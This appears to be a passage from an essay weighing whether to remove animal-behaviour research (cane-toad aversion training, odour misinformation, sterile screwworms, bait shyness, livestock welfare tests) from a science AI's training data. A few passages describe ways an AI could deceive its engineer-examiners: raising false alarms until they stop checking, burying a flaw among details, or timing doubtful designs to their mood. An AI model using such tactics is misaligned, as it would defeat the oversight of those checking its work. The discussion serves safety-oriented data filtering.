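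The researchers then released all 16 lizards with radio transmitters. Within 60 days, toads had killed three of the trained lizards and four of the untrained ones. A trial this small could have missed a modest benefit, but the aversion that seemed strong in captivity had not made the lizards safe.

Training with live toads worked much better. Ward-Fear, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *Ecological immunization*, offered small toads to wild monitors as they hunted. Nine of the 16 trained lizards survived for more than 110 days, compared with only 1 of 31 untrained lizards. The sausage and live-toad trials took place in different years and at different sites, and only the sausage trial involved captivity, so they do not prove that the sausages caused the worse result. But monitors often attack when they see something move, and seizing a toad even briefly can be fatal, so a lizard has to recognise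 a toad immediately. A sausage does not teach it what a live toad looks like.

In *Teacher toads*, Ward-Fear, Bunuba Rangers and colleagues (2024) extended the live-toad method to whole populations in the Kimberley region of Western Australia. They released about 200,000 eggs, tadpoles and young toads at three of seven sites, according to Scientific American's *Releasing Baby Cane Toads Teaches Predators to Avoid Toxic Adults*. They counted the monitors using cameras set up beside punctured tins of sardines, as they explain in The Conversation's *We can't eradicate deadly cane toads*.

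After the adult toads arrived, monitor populations at the untreated sites fell by up to 94%. Molloy (2024), in *Young 'teachers' help native wildlife avoid deadly cane toads*, reports that populations at the treated sites ended the study at between 35% and 140% of their earlier size. The worst-affected treated site still lost about two-thirds of its monitors. The researchers hope one release will be enough, because toads that settle in an area produce young that can train the next generation of lizards.

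#### Crocodiles

Freshwater crocodiles often ambush prey from the water, so they need a different kind of bait. In *Taking the bait*, Aiyer, Bell and colleagues (2022) first tested baits over water, at its edge and on land. In *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*, Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues (2024) then hung 2,395 toad carcasses just above the water. They had made the carcasses safe to eat and injected them with lithium chloride.

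Crocodiles took 92% of the toad baits on the first day and 51% on the fifth. The researchers also hung up chicken necks on those two days to check that the crocodiles were not just full. At one isolated pool, crocodiles took 76% of the chicken on the fifth day but only 26% of the toad.

Rangers counted dead crocodiles in a gorge where the team put out baits in 2021, and the researchers counted them at some unbaited pools nearby. The percentages are deaths as a share of the estimated local population.

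| Year | Baited gorge | Unbaited pools |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 60 (33%) | No figure |
| 2020 | 63 (30%) | 6 (20%) |
| 2021 | 12, including 3 after baiting | 8 (40%) |
| 2022 | 21 (11%) | 8 (36%) |

The contrast with the unbaited pools is encouraging, but there was only one unbaited site, because the researchers thought it unethical to leave more crocodiles unprotected. Nine of the 12 deaths in the gorge in 2021 came before the baiting ended, so deaths may already have been falling for some other reason. The rise in 2022 suggests that some crocodiles had forgotten their training or that untrained ones had moved in. That year the team also baited a different gorge, and recorded no deaths there after the first round.

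Crocodile populations can also come to avoid toads without human help. *Shifts in the foraging tactics of crocodiles following invasion by toxic prey* reports that this took less than eight years, which may be too long for a population losing a third of its animals in a year.

#### Northern quolls

Early results with northern quolls were promising. In *Conditioned taste aversion enhances the survival of an endangered predator imperilled by a toxic invader*, O'Donnell, Webb and Shine (2010) fed young quolls a dead toad containing a drug that causes nausea. They released 31 trained and 31 untrained quolls with radio collars. The trained animals survived up to five times longer, according to Scientific American's *Don't eat that*.

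The method failed when researchers tried it on wild populations. *Can conditioned taste aversion be deployed at a landscape level* (Indigo, 2023) describes a trial in which three populations received training baits and four did not. After toads arrived, the treated populations fell by 94% and the untreated ones by 65%.

There are several possible explanations. Most quolls lost their aversion within 120 days, and the drug dose may have been too low. The researchers did not assign sites to treatment at random, so the treated populations may have been in more danger to begin with. Some animals in earlier studies may have been born with an aversion to toads, which would have made training seem to last longer than it did. To choose between these explanations and design a better trial, researchers need to know how aversions form and fade.

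#### What the cuts would remove

The middle cut would remove all the taste-aversion trials, because they depend on vertebrate learning. A science AI would still have evidence from toxicology that small toads contain less poison, and from computer science that punishment can discourage an action. It might combine these and suggest the basic idea of taste-aversion training. But it would lack the evidence that a monitor lizard can learn from a sausage to avoid toads and still die in the wild, or that most quolls forget their training within four months. Managers would have to repeat some expensive failures to learn this.

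The light cut should keep these studies, but a crude keyword filter for animal cognition might not. It could delete *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist with a toxic invader*, for example, because the paper attributes the survival of monitors alongside toads to "a shift in cognition".

This research does reveal something about people, who also learn to avoid food that has made them sick. In Australian Geographic's *Taste training for northern quolls*, the ecologist Rick Shine explained the method by recalling that he drank too much scotch one night at 18 and, at 60, had not touched it since. A psychology textbook from Macmillan uses the quoll trial to teach students about taste aversion. Still, it is hard to see how an AI could use this knowledge to get a bad design past an engineer. Removing it would harm conservation considerably and make little difference to safety.

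### Protecting nests with false smells

Conservationists can also teach predators to ignore real prey. Price and Banks (2012), in *Exploiting olfactory learning in alien rats to protect birds' eggs*, tested this on wild black rats in Australia. In some areas, they put out the smell of nesting quail for a week before adding artificial nests with eggs. In others, they introduced the smell and the nests at the same time. Over the next week, egg survival was 62% higher where the rats had first met the smell without food.

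The rats had apparently habituated to the smell. Blumstein notes in a commentary that spreading it widely worked no better than putting it only at the nests, which suggests that the rats had learned to ignore it and were not just struggling to find its source. Researchers have since adapted the approach to protect newly sown wheat from mice.

#### A trial on New Zealand riverbeds

Norbury, Price and colleagues (2021), in *Misinformation tactics protect rare birds from problem predators*, tried the method on a much larger scale. Plovers, wrybills and oystercatchers nest on open riverbeds in New Zealand, where introduced ferrets, cats and hedgehogs eat their eggs. The researchers grouped four sites of around 1,000 hectares each into two pairs of similar sites. They treated one site in each pair with bird odour in 2016 and the other in 2017. Switching the treated sites helped to separate the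 effect of the odour from lasting differences between sites, such as the number of ferrets.

The team extracted odour from chickens, quail and gulls and mixed it with petroleum jelly. Every three days, they smeared it on rocks at 300 to 400 points per site, which took three people about seven hours. They started about five weeks before the birds nested. Predators can treat different bird smells as one category, so the method does not require the smell of the protected species. The Ecological Society of America's *Invasive hedgehogs and ferrets habituate to and categorize smells* explains that conservationists can instead use chicken or quail odour, which is easy to get.

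Suppose a ferret has found food at 3 of the last 10 bird smells it investigated. A simulation for the project predicted that a ferret would come across 46 to 77 odour points in 27 days. After 46 smells with no food, the ferret's success rate would be 3 in 56, or about 5%, so the next smell would hardly be worth following. A hedgehog would come across only 10 to 17 points. If it started with the same record and found no food at 10 smells, its success rate would still be 15%.

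The predators' behaviour broadly fits this account. By the time nesting began, ferrets and cats were spending only 5% to 9% as much time at the odour points as they had at first. Hedgehogs' interest rose, peaking 18 days into the nesting season. Norbury and colleagues think this was probably because the hedgehogs were coming out of hibernation hungry. Eggs are also a richer food for hedgehogs, which mostly eat invertebrates, than for ferrets and cats, which eat rabbits.

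The treatment increased hatching success 1.7-fold. The benefit lasted about 25 days for plovers and wrybills and 35 days for oystercatchers, an important part of the season because early nests tend to do best. Over 66 days, treatment cost about NZ$33 per hectare, while some trapping operations would cost about NZ$35. Trapping is cheaper if people check the traps less often, and some ground poisoning costs only NZ$5 to NZ$15, so the odour method is attractive mainly because it doesn't kill any animals.

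The researchers also simulated a population that started with 1,000 double-banded plovers. After 25 years, it had 743 more birds (127% more) with annual treatment than without it. This projection is much less certain than the hatching results. It assumes the treatment will keep working every year, although the trial lasted only two seasons, and it uses hatching rates from the pair of sites where plovers did better.

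#### The same research as a lesson in deception

Norbury and colleagues describe their method as "misinformation" and compare it to fake news. They cite experiments in which false information changed people's choices, as well as studies of how false stories spread online. The same paper contains both the research that protects the birds and material about human deception.

Blumstein draws the connection even more directly in a commentary on the rat experiment. The commentary opens with a line about deception from the Chinese military writer Sun Tzu, then describes the months before the 1973 Yom Kippur War, when Egypt held 40 military exercises on or near the Israeli border. The Israelis got used to the exercises and let down their guard, and Egypt attacked. In Blumstein's account, the rats learned to ignore the smell of quail in much the same way.

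An AI that read these papers would learn how to make someone ignore a real signal by first sending many false ones, and would have an example of this working on people. It could use this on its examiners by raising so many harmless alarms that they stopped looking closely. Deleting the introductions and commentary would not help much, because the AI could still learn the method from the experiments.

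The middle cut would remove these studies along with other research on learning, but the light cut would probably keep them. The scoring rubric gives vertebrate learning 0 points for shared theory, but these studies should get at least 2. A developer could therefore treat them separately from the toad trials and remove them while keeping most research on learning. The AI would then lose a promising way to protect nests, but it could still suggest traps and fences.

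### Behaviour that animals learn from each other

Captive breeding can prevent young animals from learning behaviour that they would normally learn from older ones. In 2001, conservationists began rebuilding a migratory population of whooping cranes in the eastern United States. They wore crane costumes while raising the chicks so that the birds would not become attached to people. In their first autumn, the young cranes followed an ultralight aircraft from Wisconsin to Florida, and after that they migrated without it.

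Thomas Mueller and colleagues analysed eight years of these later migrations in a 2013 paper. Birds that flew with older cranes kept closer to a straight route, and seven years of experience improved accuracy by 38%. Genetic relatedness had no detectable effect. The birds had first learned a route by following the aircraft, but the aircraft could not replace everything a crane parent does. The US Fish and Wildlife Service ended the aircraft-led flights after the 2015 migration, partly because the cranes were raising too few chicks in the wild.

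Mueller's paper would be hard to classify because it covers both migration, which the middle cut keeps, and social learning, which it removes. If the developer kept only the tracking data, the AI could still discover that flocks with older birds fly straighter. It would have more trouble working out how to raise a chick that will follow an aircraft, because that depends on research into how young birds become attached to a parent, which the middle cut would remove. The light cut would remove studies of how chicks respond to their human keepers.

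#### Training animals to recognise predators

Animals can also learn about danger from each other. Berger-Tal and colleagues note that training captive-bred animals before release can work better when experienced wild animals show them what to do. Only two of the translocation reports named poor responses to predators as a difficulty, while at least 12 discussed training. This may mean that training has become routine, although some managers may kill the predators instead. The results of training have varied widely.

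*Morphology, Behaviour and Evolution of Gallotia Lizards from the Canary Islands*, a 2023 review, describes how researchers used stuffed kestrels and cats to train a rare giant lizard. During or after training, most of the lizards fled or became less active outside their burrows. This is promising, but as with the toad sausages, an animal can react correctly in a test and still die after release.

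Another approach is to let animals live with a few real predators. In 2019 Alexandra Ross and colleagues reported on bilbies, rabbit-sized Australian marsupials, that had spent two years with feral cats in a fenced reserve. After being moved to an area where cats hunted, these bilbies survived better than bilbies that had lived without cats. Some had probably learned to be careful, but the cats may also have killed the least wary animals before the move.

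The middle cut would remove research on training but keep the principle of natural selection. An AI could therefore still suggest exposing a population to predators over several generations, but it would be much less help to a manager who had to prepare captive animals for release next month.

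## Pest management: mating, baits and learned avoidance

Most of the behaviour problems that conservationists report involve vertebrates, but many of the most costly pests are insects. A cut that spares invertebrate research should therefore harm pest management less than conservation. Control programmes can depend heavily on how an insect mates, as with the New World screwworm, a fly that returned to the United States in 2026.

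### The screwworm's return

A female screwworm lays her eggs in an open wound, which may be no bigger than a tick bite. The larvae eat living flesh, and the growing wound attracts more females, so an untreated animal can die. The United States declared the fly eradicated in 1966, but outbreaks continued for years. Gutierrez, Ponti and Arias (2019), in *Deconstructing the eradication of new world screwworm in North America*, date the last locally acquired case of that era to 1982.

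Officials confirmed the first Texas case of the new screwworm outbreak, in a calf, in early June 2026. The outbreak looked small at first, with official figures of 30 infested animals in June, 14 in July and 4 in August, according to the news site KSL. KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026) reports 36 cases in October, 104 in November and a total of 191 by 29 November. Officials classed 94 of those cases as inactive. *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* (Gibbs, 2026) explains that this label applies to the individual animal, and that the area around it may still have flies.

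The main way to control screwworms is to release sterile ones. Aircraft drop flies that a factory has sterilised with radiation, and wild females that mate with them have no young. When the outbreak began, officials were releasing about 4 million sterile flies a week near the Mexican border, according to KERA News' *Here's what officials are doing to stop the spread* (2026). Within a few months they had released a billion in Texas.

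*USDA races to breed sterile flies to combat screwworm in Texas* (Birenbaum, 2026) reports expert estimates that eradicating the screwworm will take 500 to 700 million sterile flies a week. A plant in Panama produces about 100 million. A second plant, which opened in Mexico in June, should eventually match it, but FOX 26 Houston's *USDA begins hiring for new Texas fly-breeding facility* described its output in November as still increasing. The United States also has to share these flies with Panama and Mexico. A plant under construction in Texas should add 300 million a week once fully running. Meanwhile, *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (Davies, 2026) reports that the shortage is hampering the response.

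### How sterile males shrink a population

Edward Knipling, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture, thought of the sterile insect technique in 1937. *A Personal Account of Developing the Sterile Insect Technique* (Baumhover, 2002) describes how his colleagues made it work. They irradiated flies late in the pupal stage. The radiation caused lethal mutations in the males' sperm, but the males could still fly and mate because most of the adult body had already formed. When a wild female mates with one of these males, she lays eggs, but the embryos die before they hatch. Because she usually mates only once, she is unlikely to mate with a fertile male later.

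A simple formula gives the size of the next generation:

next generation = W × R × W / (W + cS)

W is the number of wild males, which the formula assumes equals the number of wild females. S is the number of sterile males. R is how many times the population would multiply in a generation without sterile flies. The competitiveness, c, is a sterile male's mating success relative to a wild male's. The fraction W / (W + cS) is the share of wild females that mate with a fertile male.

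Suppose there are 1 million wild males and 9 million sterile ones, and R is 5. If sterile males are as successful as wild ones at mating, c is 1 and only one female in ten has young. The next generation is 1 million × 5 × 1/10, or 500,000, so the population halves. If c is 0.3, the 9 million sterile males have the same effect as 2.7 million fully competitive ones. The next generation is 1 million × 5 × 1/3.7, or 1.35 million, so the population grows by 35% despite the releases. The population stays level when 1 + 9c equals 5, which makes c 4/9, or about 0.44.

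The difference soon becomes enormous if the programme goes on releasing 9 million sterile males in every generation.

| Generation | Wild males if c = 1 | Wild males if c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 | 1,350,000 |
| 2 | 132,000 | 2,250,000 |
| 3 | 9,500 | 5,130,000 |
| 4 | 50 | 16,800,000 |

The last figure is unrealistic, since the flies would run short of wounds, but the collapse in the middle column is much like what happened on the Caribbean island of Curaçao in 1954. Baumhover's team first released 200 sterile flies per square mile each week. Only 15% of the egg masses they collected were sterile, and the population kept growing. They then tested two release rates on different halves of the island. At 200 flies per square mile, 28% of egg masses were sterile, and at 800, 53% were. The team then released about 800 per square mile across the whole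 island, at a time of year when the wild population was already falling. Sterility reached 100% by the seventh week, and the fly disappeared from the island.

A later campaign in Broward County, Florida, came close to the break-even point. For eight weeks in the winter of 1958–59, about 75% of egg masses were sterile, yet cases did not fall. This can happen because, by the formula, a population with an R of 5 still grows by 25% if a quarter of the females have young. Cases dropped only after the programme raised its weekly releases from 400 to 10,600 sterile males per square mile and sent more inspectors to find and spray infested herds.

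The sterile insect technique is easier to use when females mate only once, but it doesn't depend on this. If females mated several times and used every male's sperm equally, the same share of their eggs would be fertile on average as if they had mated once. The technique works less well when females that have mated with a factory-reared sterile male are more likely to mate again, or when these males are worse at getting a mate.

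### Whether factory males can compete

The United States had 473 screwworm cases in 1971 and about 95,600 in 1972, although the programme was releasing an average of 135 million sterile flies a week as the population built up. In 1976 Guy Bush and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Science*. They argued that generations of rearing in warm, constant factory conditions had favoured one form of an enzyme that flies use to power flight, and that the resulting males competed poorly outdoors. This would have lowered c in the formula without anyone noticing.

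Other researchers disputed this. Gutierrez and colleagues quote a 1993 assessment that factory flies clearly differed from wild ones, but that evidence was lacking for any disadvantage in the field. Their own analysis points to the weather. The year before the outbreak was mild, and a wet monsoon brought winds that can carry flies north from Mexico. In a statistical model, cold and rainfall in the previous year explained 63% of the variation in the logarithm of case numbers, while the number of sterile flies released had no significant effect.

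That last result does not show the releases were useless, because managers have reason to release more flies when they expect more cases. The ecologist J. L. Readshaw went further in the 1980s, calling the eradication a "grand delusion" that would end when the weather favored the flies again. It did in several years after 1982, but the flies did not return.

The programme may also have dropped its flies in the wrong places. Male screwworms gather at particular spots to wait for females and don't travel far, so a sterile male that lands a few kilometres away may never meet an unmated female. *Responses of the Screwworm, Cochliomyia Hominivorax, to Two Sterile Male Release Methods* describes a 1976 test of this in South Texas. In one area, aircraft released flies in batches of 400 along lanes 2 km apart. Elsewhere, they dropped the standard batches of 2,000 along lanes 8 km apart. Wild females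 mated with sterile males most often in the first area, even though it received fewer flies per square kilometre. The density of egg masses was about the same under both methods, so the higher mating rate had not yet reduced the population.

Gutierrez and colleagues estimated the programme's combined losses from poor males and poor release methods. They calculated how many sterile flies would have been enough if every male had been fully competitive and had landed near an unmated female. In southern Mexico, the programme released more than 30 times that number. After allowing for how often wild females mated with sterile males, they put the average efficacy at about 1.7%, which they present as very rough.

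A low R can explain how eradication succeeded despite such low efficacy. Wild populations in the tropics took 54 to 139 days to double, which, with a life cycle of about 21 days, gives an R of only about 1.1 to 1.3. If R is 1.3 and there are nine sterile males for every wild one, the break-even value of c is about 0.03, compared with 0.44 when R is 5. Enough sterile males can therefore eliminate a slow-growing population even if they compete poorly. Olive flies multiply faster and have proved much harder to control with sterile males, perhaps partly because factory-reared and wild flies are ready to mate at different times.

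Engineers are now trying to produce only male flies, because half of those that the factories release are female and can distract the sterile males from wild females. *A transgenic male-only strain of the New World screwworm* reports that three genetically altered strains did well in tests of mating success and competition between males. In June 2026 US regulators gave emergency authorisation to a male-only strain called NovoFly, but the government had not yet added it to its releases, according to Breakthrough Journal's *Bioengineering the Ultimate Honeypot*.

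A restricted science AI could do much of this work from population-level data. Given release rates, weather records and the share of egg masses that hatch, it could estimate c and warn that the programme was below break-even. To raise c, it would have to know why c was low. The programme needs a new strain if the factory has bred weak fliers, but flight lanes closer together if healthy males are landing too far from the females. Telling these causes apart takes research on how flies mate, which the vertebrate cut would keep and the full cut would remove.

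### Confusing males with scent

Growers can also interfere with mating without rearing insects. A female moth attracts males by releasing a pheromone, a chemical signal to her own species, and males fly upwind along the scent. In mating disruption, growers or foresters fill the air with a synthetic copy of the pheromone. Males may then follow false trails, lose the female's scent in the background, or stop responding because their senses have adapted or they have habituated.

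In 2005 Ksenia Tcheslavskaia and colleagues reported a field trial against the spongy moth, whose caterpillars strip forests of their leaves. Aircraft treated plots in Virginia with six different doses of the moth's pheromone. Doses of 15 grams per hectare or more reduced females' mating success by over 99%. The effect of lower doses unexpectedly faded as the season went on.

These populations were sparse, which suits the method. Where moths are crowded, a male can come across a female without following a long trail of scent. The best way to apply the pheromone also depends on how it confuses the males. If they are mainly chasing false trails, a forester needs enough separate sources to outnumber the females. If the background hides the females' scent, the strength and even spread of the synthetic pheromone matter more. An AI that had learned only the chemistry could make the compound but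 would have little idea how to use it. The same is true of push–pull planting, which uses some plants to repel insects from a crop and others to draw them away.

### Pests that avoid poison

Rats are hard to poison because they are wary of new food. A rat often eats a little and waits. If the bait makes the rat ill without killing it, the rat develops the same kind of taste aversion that conservationists try to teach predators of cane toads. Pest controllers call this bait shyness.

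Pest controllers have two main ways to get around rats' learned avoidance of bait. They can put out harmless bait for several days, so that rats come to eat it freely, and then add a fast poison. Or they can use an anticoagulant such as warfarin, which came into use around 1950 and takes days to kill. By the time the rat feels ill, it has eaten a lethal amount and doesn't connect the illness with the bait.

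The bait still has to compete with other available food. Robards and Saunders (1998), in *Food preferences of house mice*, offered captive mice different grains and additives to find a more attractive bait. The mice liked soft wheat, canary seed and rice best, particularly with fish meal. None of the other flavours, dyes or additives made a significant difference, a result that would not have been predictable from chemistry.

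Some rats have also evolved physical resistance to warfarin. An AI could learn about the genes involved, whichever cut is made to its biology. But a rat that eats poison and survives looks the same in a population count as a rat that avoids the bait. A stronger poison may kill the resistant rat but won't affect one that doesn't eat it. Weighing the leftover bait helps to tell the two apart, provided the AI knows that bait shyness exists.

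Avoidance can also evolve without learning. Pest controllers often mixed cockroach poison with glucose, a sugar that German cockroaches normally like. In 1993 Jules Silverman and Donald Bieman described cockroaches that refused glucose and passed this aversion on to their young. Twenty years later Ayako Wada-Katsumata, Silverman and Coby Schal found that glucose sets off these cockroaches' taste cells for bitter substances. Cockroaches with this trait had survived the baits and bred. Manufacturers can respond by changing the sugar, which would not help if the cockroaches had developed resistance to the poison itself.

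Mosquitoes seem able to learn to avoid insecticide. In 2022 Seynabou Sougoufara and colleagues exposed mosquitoes to a nonlethal dose, then let them try to reach a meal through a treated net. Among *Aedes aegypti*, which spreads dengue, about 15% of those with earlier exposure went through the net, compared with 58% of those without. The previously exposed mosquitoes were also more likely to survive the test. This laboratory result doesn't show how often wild mosquitoes survive a first contact or how long they remember it. If the result holds in people's homes, surveys that look only for resistance genes will overestimate how well nets and sprays work.

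### Hiding wheat from mice

In the trial that protected shorebirds' nests in New Zealand, predators learned to ignore the smell of birds. Some of the same researchers have tested a related method on house mice, which dig up newly sown wheat by following the smell of the seeds. The mouse trial, which they describe in The Conversation, took place in May 2021, during a mouse plague, on a 27-hectare field in New South Wales with more than 300 mice per hectare.

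The researchers divided 60 plots among five treatments. On some plots they sprayed diluted wheat germ oil straight after sowing and several more times until the seedlings appeared. Each spraying gave off as much smell as about 50 times the number of seeds in the plot. The oil camouflaged the seeds by making everything smell of wheat, so a mouse could not tell where they were. The mice did not have to learn anything for this to work.

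Other plots got the oil from six days before sowing until a week after. The researchers expected the mice on these plots to learn to ignore the smell, as the predators in New Zealand had. The remaining plots were controls, which the researchers sprayed with canola oil, walked on or left alone.

| Result after two weeks, compared with controls | Oil after sowing only | Oil before and after sowing |
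|---|---|---|
| Reduction in mouse damage | 63% | 74% |
| Reduction in estimated seedling losses | 53% | 72% |

The University of Sydney's *New technique substantially reduces mouse damage to crops even during plagues* (2023) attributes the better result in the last column to mice having learned to ignore the smell. The researchers, however, found no statistically significant difference between the two oil treatments and concluded that camouflage was the most likely cause of the reduction in both.

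The design could not easily have separated learning from camouflage, because the plots with oil before sowing also had oil afterwards. To isolate learning, researchers would need plots with oil before sowing and none after. The distinction affects a farmer's costs, since there is little point in spraying an empty field for a week if camouflage provides nearly all the protection.

Mouse plagues can exceed 1,000 animals per hectare, according to Science News' *Camouflaging wheat with a wheat smell could be a new approach*. The method could work less well then, because hungrier mice might dig at random. The university states that mice can't evolve resistance, because the oil has the same smell that they use to find wheat. But the cockroaches evolved to reject a sugar they had relied on, and mice could similarly come to depend on another clue, such as disturbed soil.

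Camouflage would also work on people. An AI could hide a flaw from an engineer by burying it among hundreds of details that looked equally important, without first training the engineer to ignore anything. But a developer would gain little by removing the mouse trial to prevent this, because the idea that noise can hide a signal is basic to engineering.

### What would survive each cut

The light cut would barely affect pest management. The more severe cuts would have the following effects.

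| Research | Middle cut | Vertebrate cut | Full cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons, resistance genes, barriers and pest counts | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Insect mating and pheromones | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| Insects that avoid baits or insecticides | Kept | Kept | Removed, apart from some genetics |
| Odour camouflage against mice | Kept, if separated from learning | Removed | Removed |
| Bait shyness in rats | Removed | Removed | Removed |

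The wheat trial would be awkward for a developer who chose the middle cut, which keeps research on how mice find food but removes research on learning. Camouflage falls under finding food, while the treatment before sowing falls under learning. A filter that works on whole papers would probably remove both, including the part that seems to have protected the wheat.

Under the vertebrate cut, most behaviour-based pest control would remain, because most of it targets insects. The main loss would be in controlling rodents, which destroy an estimated 70 million tonnes of grain a year. An AI could still recommend warfarin, because it would know from toxicology that warfarin kills rats, and it could suggest traps and better grain stores. It would be much less useful for designing a new bait or finding out why an old one had stopped working.

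The full cut would leave pest management with poisons, pest-resistant crops, physical barriers and forecasts based on weather and pest counts. These can achieve a lot. Cotton that produces its own insecticide, for example, did much to reduce the pink bollworm, a moth the United States also fought by releasing sterile moths. But the AI would lose most of what it needs to improve a sterile insect programme or plan mating disruption, and it might mistake a cockroach's dislike of glucose for resistance to poison.

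In return, the developer would withhold very little about people, because a screwworm's mating habits don't help predict what an engineer will approve. The histories of these programmes contain more about people. Baumhover recalls ranchers who stopped treating their calves because they thought the fly had gone, and others who kept old screwworm samples to test the inspectors or get free insecticide. Baumhover also considers whether a factory worker released fertile flies to prolong a well-paid job. These accounts appear in an entomology journal, so both the light cut and the vertebrate cut would let them through unless the developer also filtered individual passages.

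## Livestock welfare: judging how animals feel

Animal welfare is partly about how animals feel, so a farmer can't judge a barn by a simple count, as a pest controller can judge a bait by counting the pests that are left. The Scottish Animal Welfare Commission's *Good Food Nation animal welfare indicators* defines welfare as an animal's mental and physical state as it experiences its surroundings. Vets can assess much of the physical state without behavioural science, but researchers assessing the mental state depend largely on what animals do.

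### Why health and yield are not enough

Farm animals can grow, breed and produce well in conditions they would leave if they could. People have bred hens to lay almost an egg a day. A hen will keep laying in a bare cage even if she paces for an hour beforehand looking for somewhere to nest, so a farmer could not detect the problem from egg records.

Lawmakers need answers to questions like this. The European Commission has promised revised rules for laying hens and meat chickens by the end of 2026 and a proposal on pigs in 2027, according to Food Ingredients First's *EU Livestock Strategy revives cage-free farming push as Brussels targets protein security*. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) gives the Commission its scientific advice. EFSA's *Advancing Scientific Knowledge on the Welfare of Turkeys on farm* (2026) lists opinions since 2022 on animals including pigs, chickens, cattle,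 ducks, fur animals and turkeys.

### Letting animals choose

In a preference test, researchers offer an animal two or more options and record which it picks. In 2000 Helle Kristensen and colleagues let laying hens move between fresh air and air containing 25 or 45 parts per million of ammonia, a gas that rises from droppings. The hens foraged, preened and rested more in the fresh air. They did not clearly prefer 25 parts per million to 45, which suggests the lower level was already unpleasant.

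An AI without behavioural research could reach a similar limit from medicine. In EFSA's opinion *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm*, Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) conclude that ammonia above 25 parts per million harms the birds' eyes and lungs, and that levels below 10 should not. Preference tests matter more when the wrong choice causes no disease. The same opinion lists peat, sand and wood shavings as turkeys' preferred nesting materials, a preference nobody could work out from the birds' anatomy.

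A choice shows only which option an animal likes better. Both options may be bad, or the animal may hardly care which it gets. Animals also choose things that harm them, as cattle do when they gorge on grain.

### Making animals pay

Demand tests measure how much an animal wants something by making the animal work for it. The best-known example concerns mink, which fur farms keep in small wire cages. Defenders of the farms argued that the mink had adapted, since they bred successfully and were in excellent health. Opponents replied that wild mink patrol territories 1 to 4 km long and dive for prey.

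Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, gave each of 16 farm-raised mink a standard cage with doors to seven other compartments. Six of these each had one feature: a pool of water 20 cm deep, a nest box of hay, a raised platform, toys, a tunnel, or a daily change of objects such as traffic cones. The seventh was empty. The researchers then made the doors harder to push by adding weights of up to 1.25 kg, keeping each weight for a week.

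They borrowed several measures of value from economics. One was the price elasticity of demand, which compares the change in visits with the change in price:

elasticity = ln(new visits / old visits) / ln(new price / old price)

If doubling the weight on a door reduces visits from 20 a day to 18, the elasticity is about −0.15, and the resource is close to a necessity. If visits fall to 8 instead, the elasticity is about −1.3, and the resource is more of a luxury. The mink valued the pool most on all four measures the researchers used. Milius's *Consumer survey* reports that, over the whole experiment, the mink pushed 17% more weight to reach the pool than to reach the hay, their second choice.

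The researchers then shut 14 of the mink out of one compartment at a time for 24 hours. Cortisol, a hormone that rises under stress, went up by 34% in the animals' urine when they lost the pool and by 50% when they lost their food. It did not rise when they lost the hay or the empty compartment.

This is good evidence that seventy generations in captivity had not removed the urge to swim, but weaker evidence that an ordinary farm mink misses swimming, because these animals had learned that the pool was there. The mink with the largest rise in cortisol after losing the pool also tended to be the most active, so exercise may explain part of the rise. EFSA's 2025 opinion, *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, still draws on these results. It adds that when doors were heavier, mink visited less often but stayed longer, so counting visits can understate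 how much they value a resource.

### Testing for optimism

Preference and demand tests show what an animal wants but not what mood it is in. To study mood, researchers use judgement-bias tests, which check whether an animal responds to an ambiguous cue as if it predicts something good or something bad. The tests are adapted from the finding that anxious and depressed people tend to interpret ambiguous events unfavourably, such as by taking a friend's late reply as a snub.

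The first such test, published in 2004, used nine rats. They learned to press a lever at one tone to get food, and to leave it alone at another to avoid 30 seconds of white noise. Some of the rats then moved to unpredictable housing, where the cage might be tilted, the bedding damp or a strange rat inside. After nine days the researchers played tones pitched between the two. Rats from the unpredictable housing were slower to press for the food tone and for the ambiguous tones closest to it. They seemed to expect good outcomes less than the other rats did, but not to expect bad outcomes more.

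Many researchers have since used the method. *Optimism, pessimism and judgement bias in animals* (Lagisz, Zidar and colleagues, 2020) combined 459 results from 71 studies of 22 species. Animals in better conditions responded more optimistically, but the average effect was small. Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations, was 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.37. If you picked one animal at random from each group, the one from the better conditions would be the more optimistic about 56% of the time. An experiment would need about 390 animals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such an effect.

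When Lagisz and colleagues used only the cue with the largest effect in the expected direction from each comparison, the average effect rose to about 0.6. Detecting an effect that large would take only about 44 animals per group, but choosing the best cue after seeing the results exaggerates the effect. Results also varied widely between studies, and most studies did not report whether the people recording the behaviour knew which treatment each animal had received.

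The average effect was 0.37 in males but only 0.10 in females, too small to distinguish from zero. This is the most awkward result for farming, because dairy cows and laying hens are all female. However, the difference between the sexes narrowly missed statistical significance, so it may not be real.

An AI could apply this research to the engineers who examine its work. An engineer in a good mood may be more likely to read an ambiguous test result as a pass, so the AI could save its doubtful designs for a day when everything else had gone well.

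### How farms use behavioural research

#### Space for turkeys

EFSA's turkey opinion recommends space allowances based on what the birds do. EFSA's experts estimated how much room a turkey needs to stand, walk, forage, flap its wings and bathe in dust, how often it does each, and how far it keeps from other birds. The opinion's plain-language summary gives a minimum of 0.49 m² for a 7 kg bird and 0.82 m² for a 25 kg bird, more than farms now provide.

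A 7 kg turkey that is standing, sitting or feeding takes up only about 0.10 m². An AI that knew the bird's size but not its behaviour might allow it a fifth of the recommended space. The exact figures are uncertain because they depend on expert judgement. For instance, the experts' 90% range for the distance between hens was 17 to 61 cm.

#### Tail biting in pigs

Pigs in crowded or barren pens sometimes bite each other's tails, causing serious wounds. Farmers often cut the tails short when the pigs are young, which reduces the damage but doesn't remove the cause. Pigs naturally explore by rooting and chewing, and in a bare pen another pig's tail may be the most interesting thing to chew. Straw helps because it gives them something else to root in and chew, but counting wounds would not suggest this remedy.

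Pigs also tend to hold their tails low before an outbreak of tail biting. In 2018 Rick D'Eath and colleagues trained 3D cameras on 23 groups of pigs with intact tails. Their software distinguished low tails from others with 73.9% accuracy. Low tails became more common before outbreaks, which occurred in 15 of the groups. A single reading is often wrong, but the trend across a pen can give a farmer time to add straw or remove the biter.

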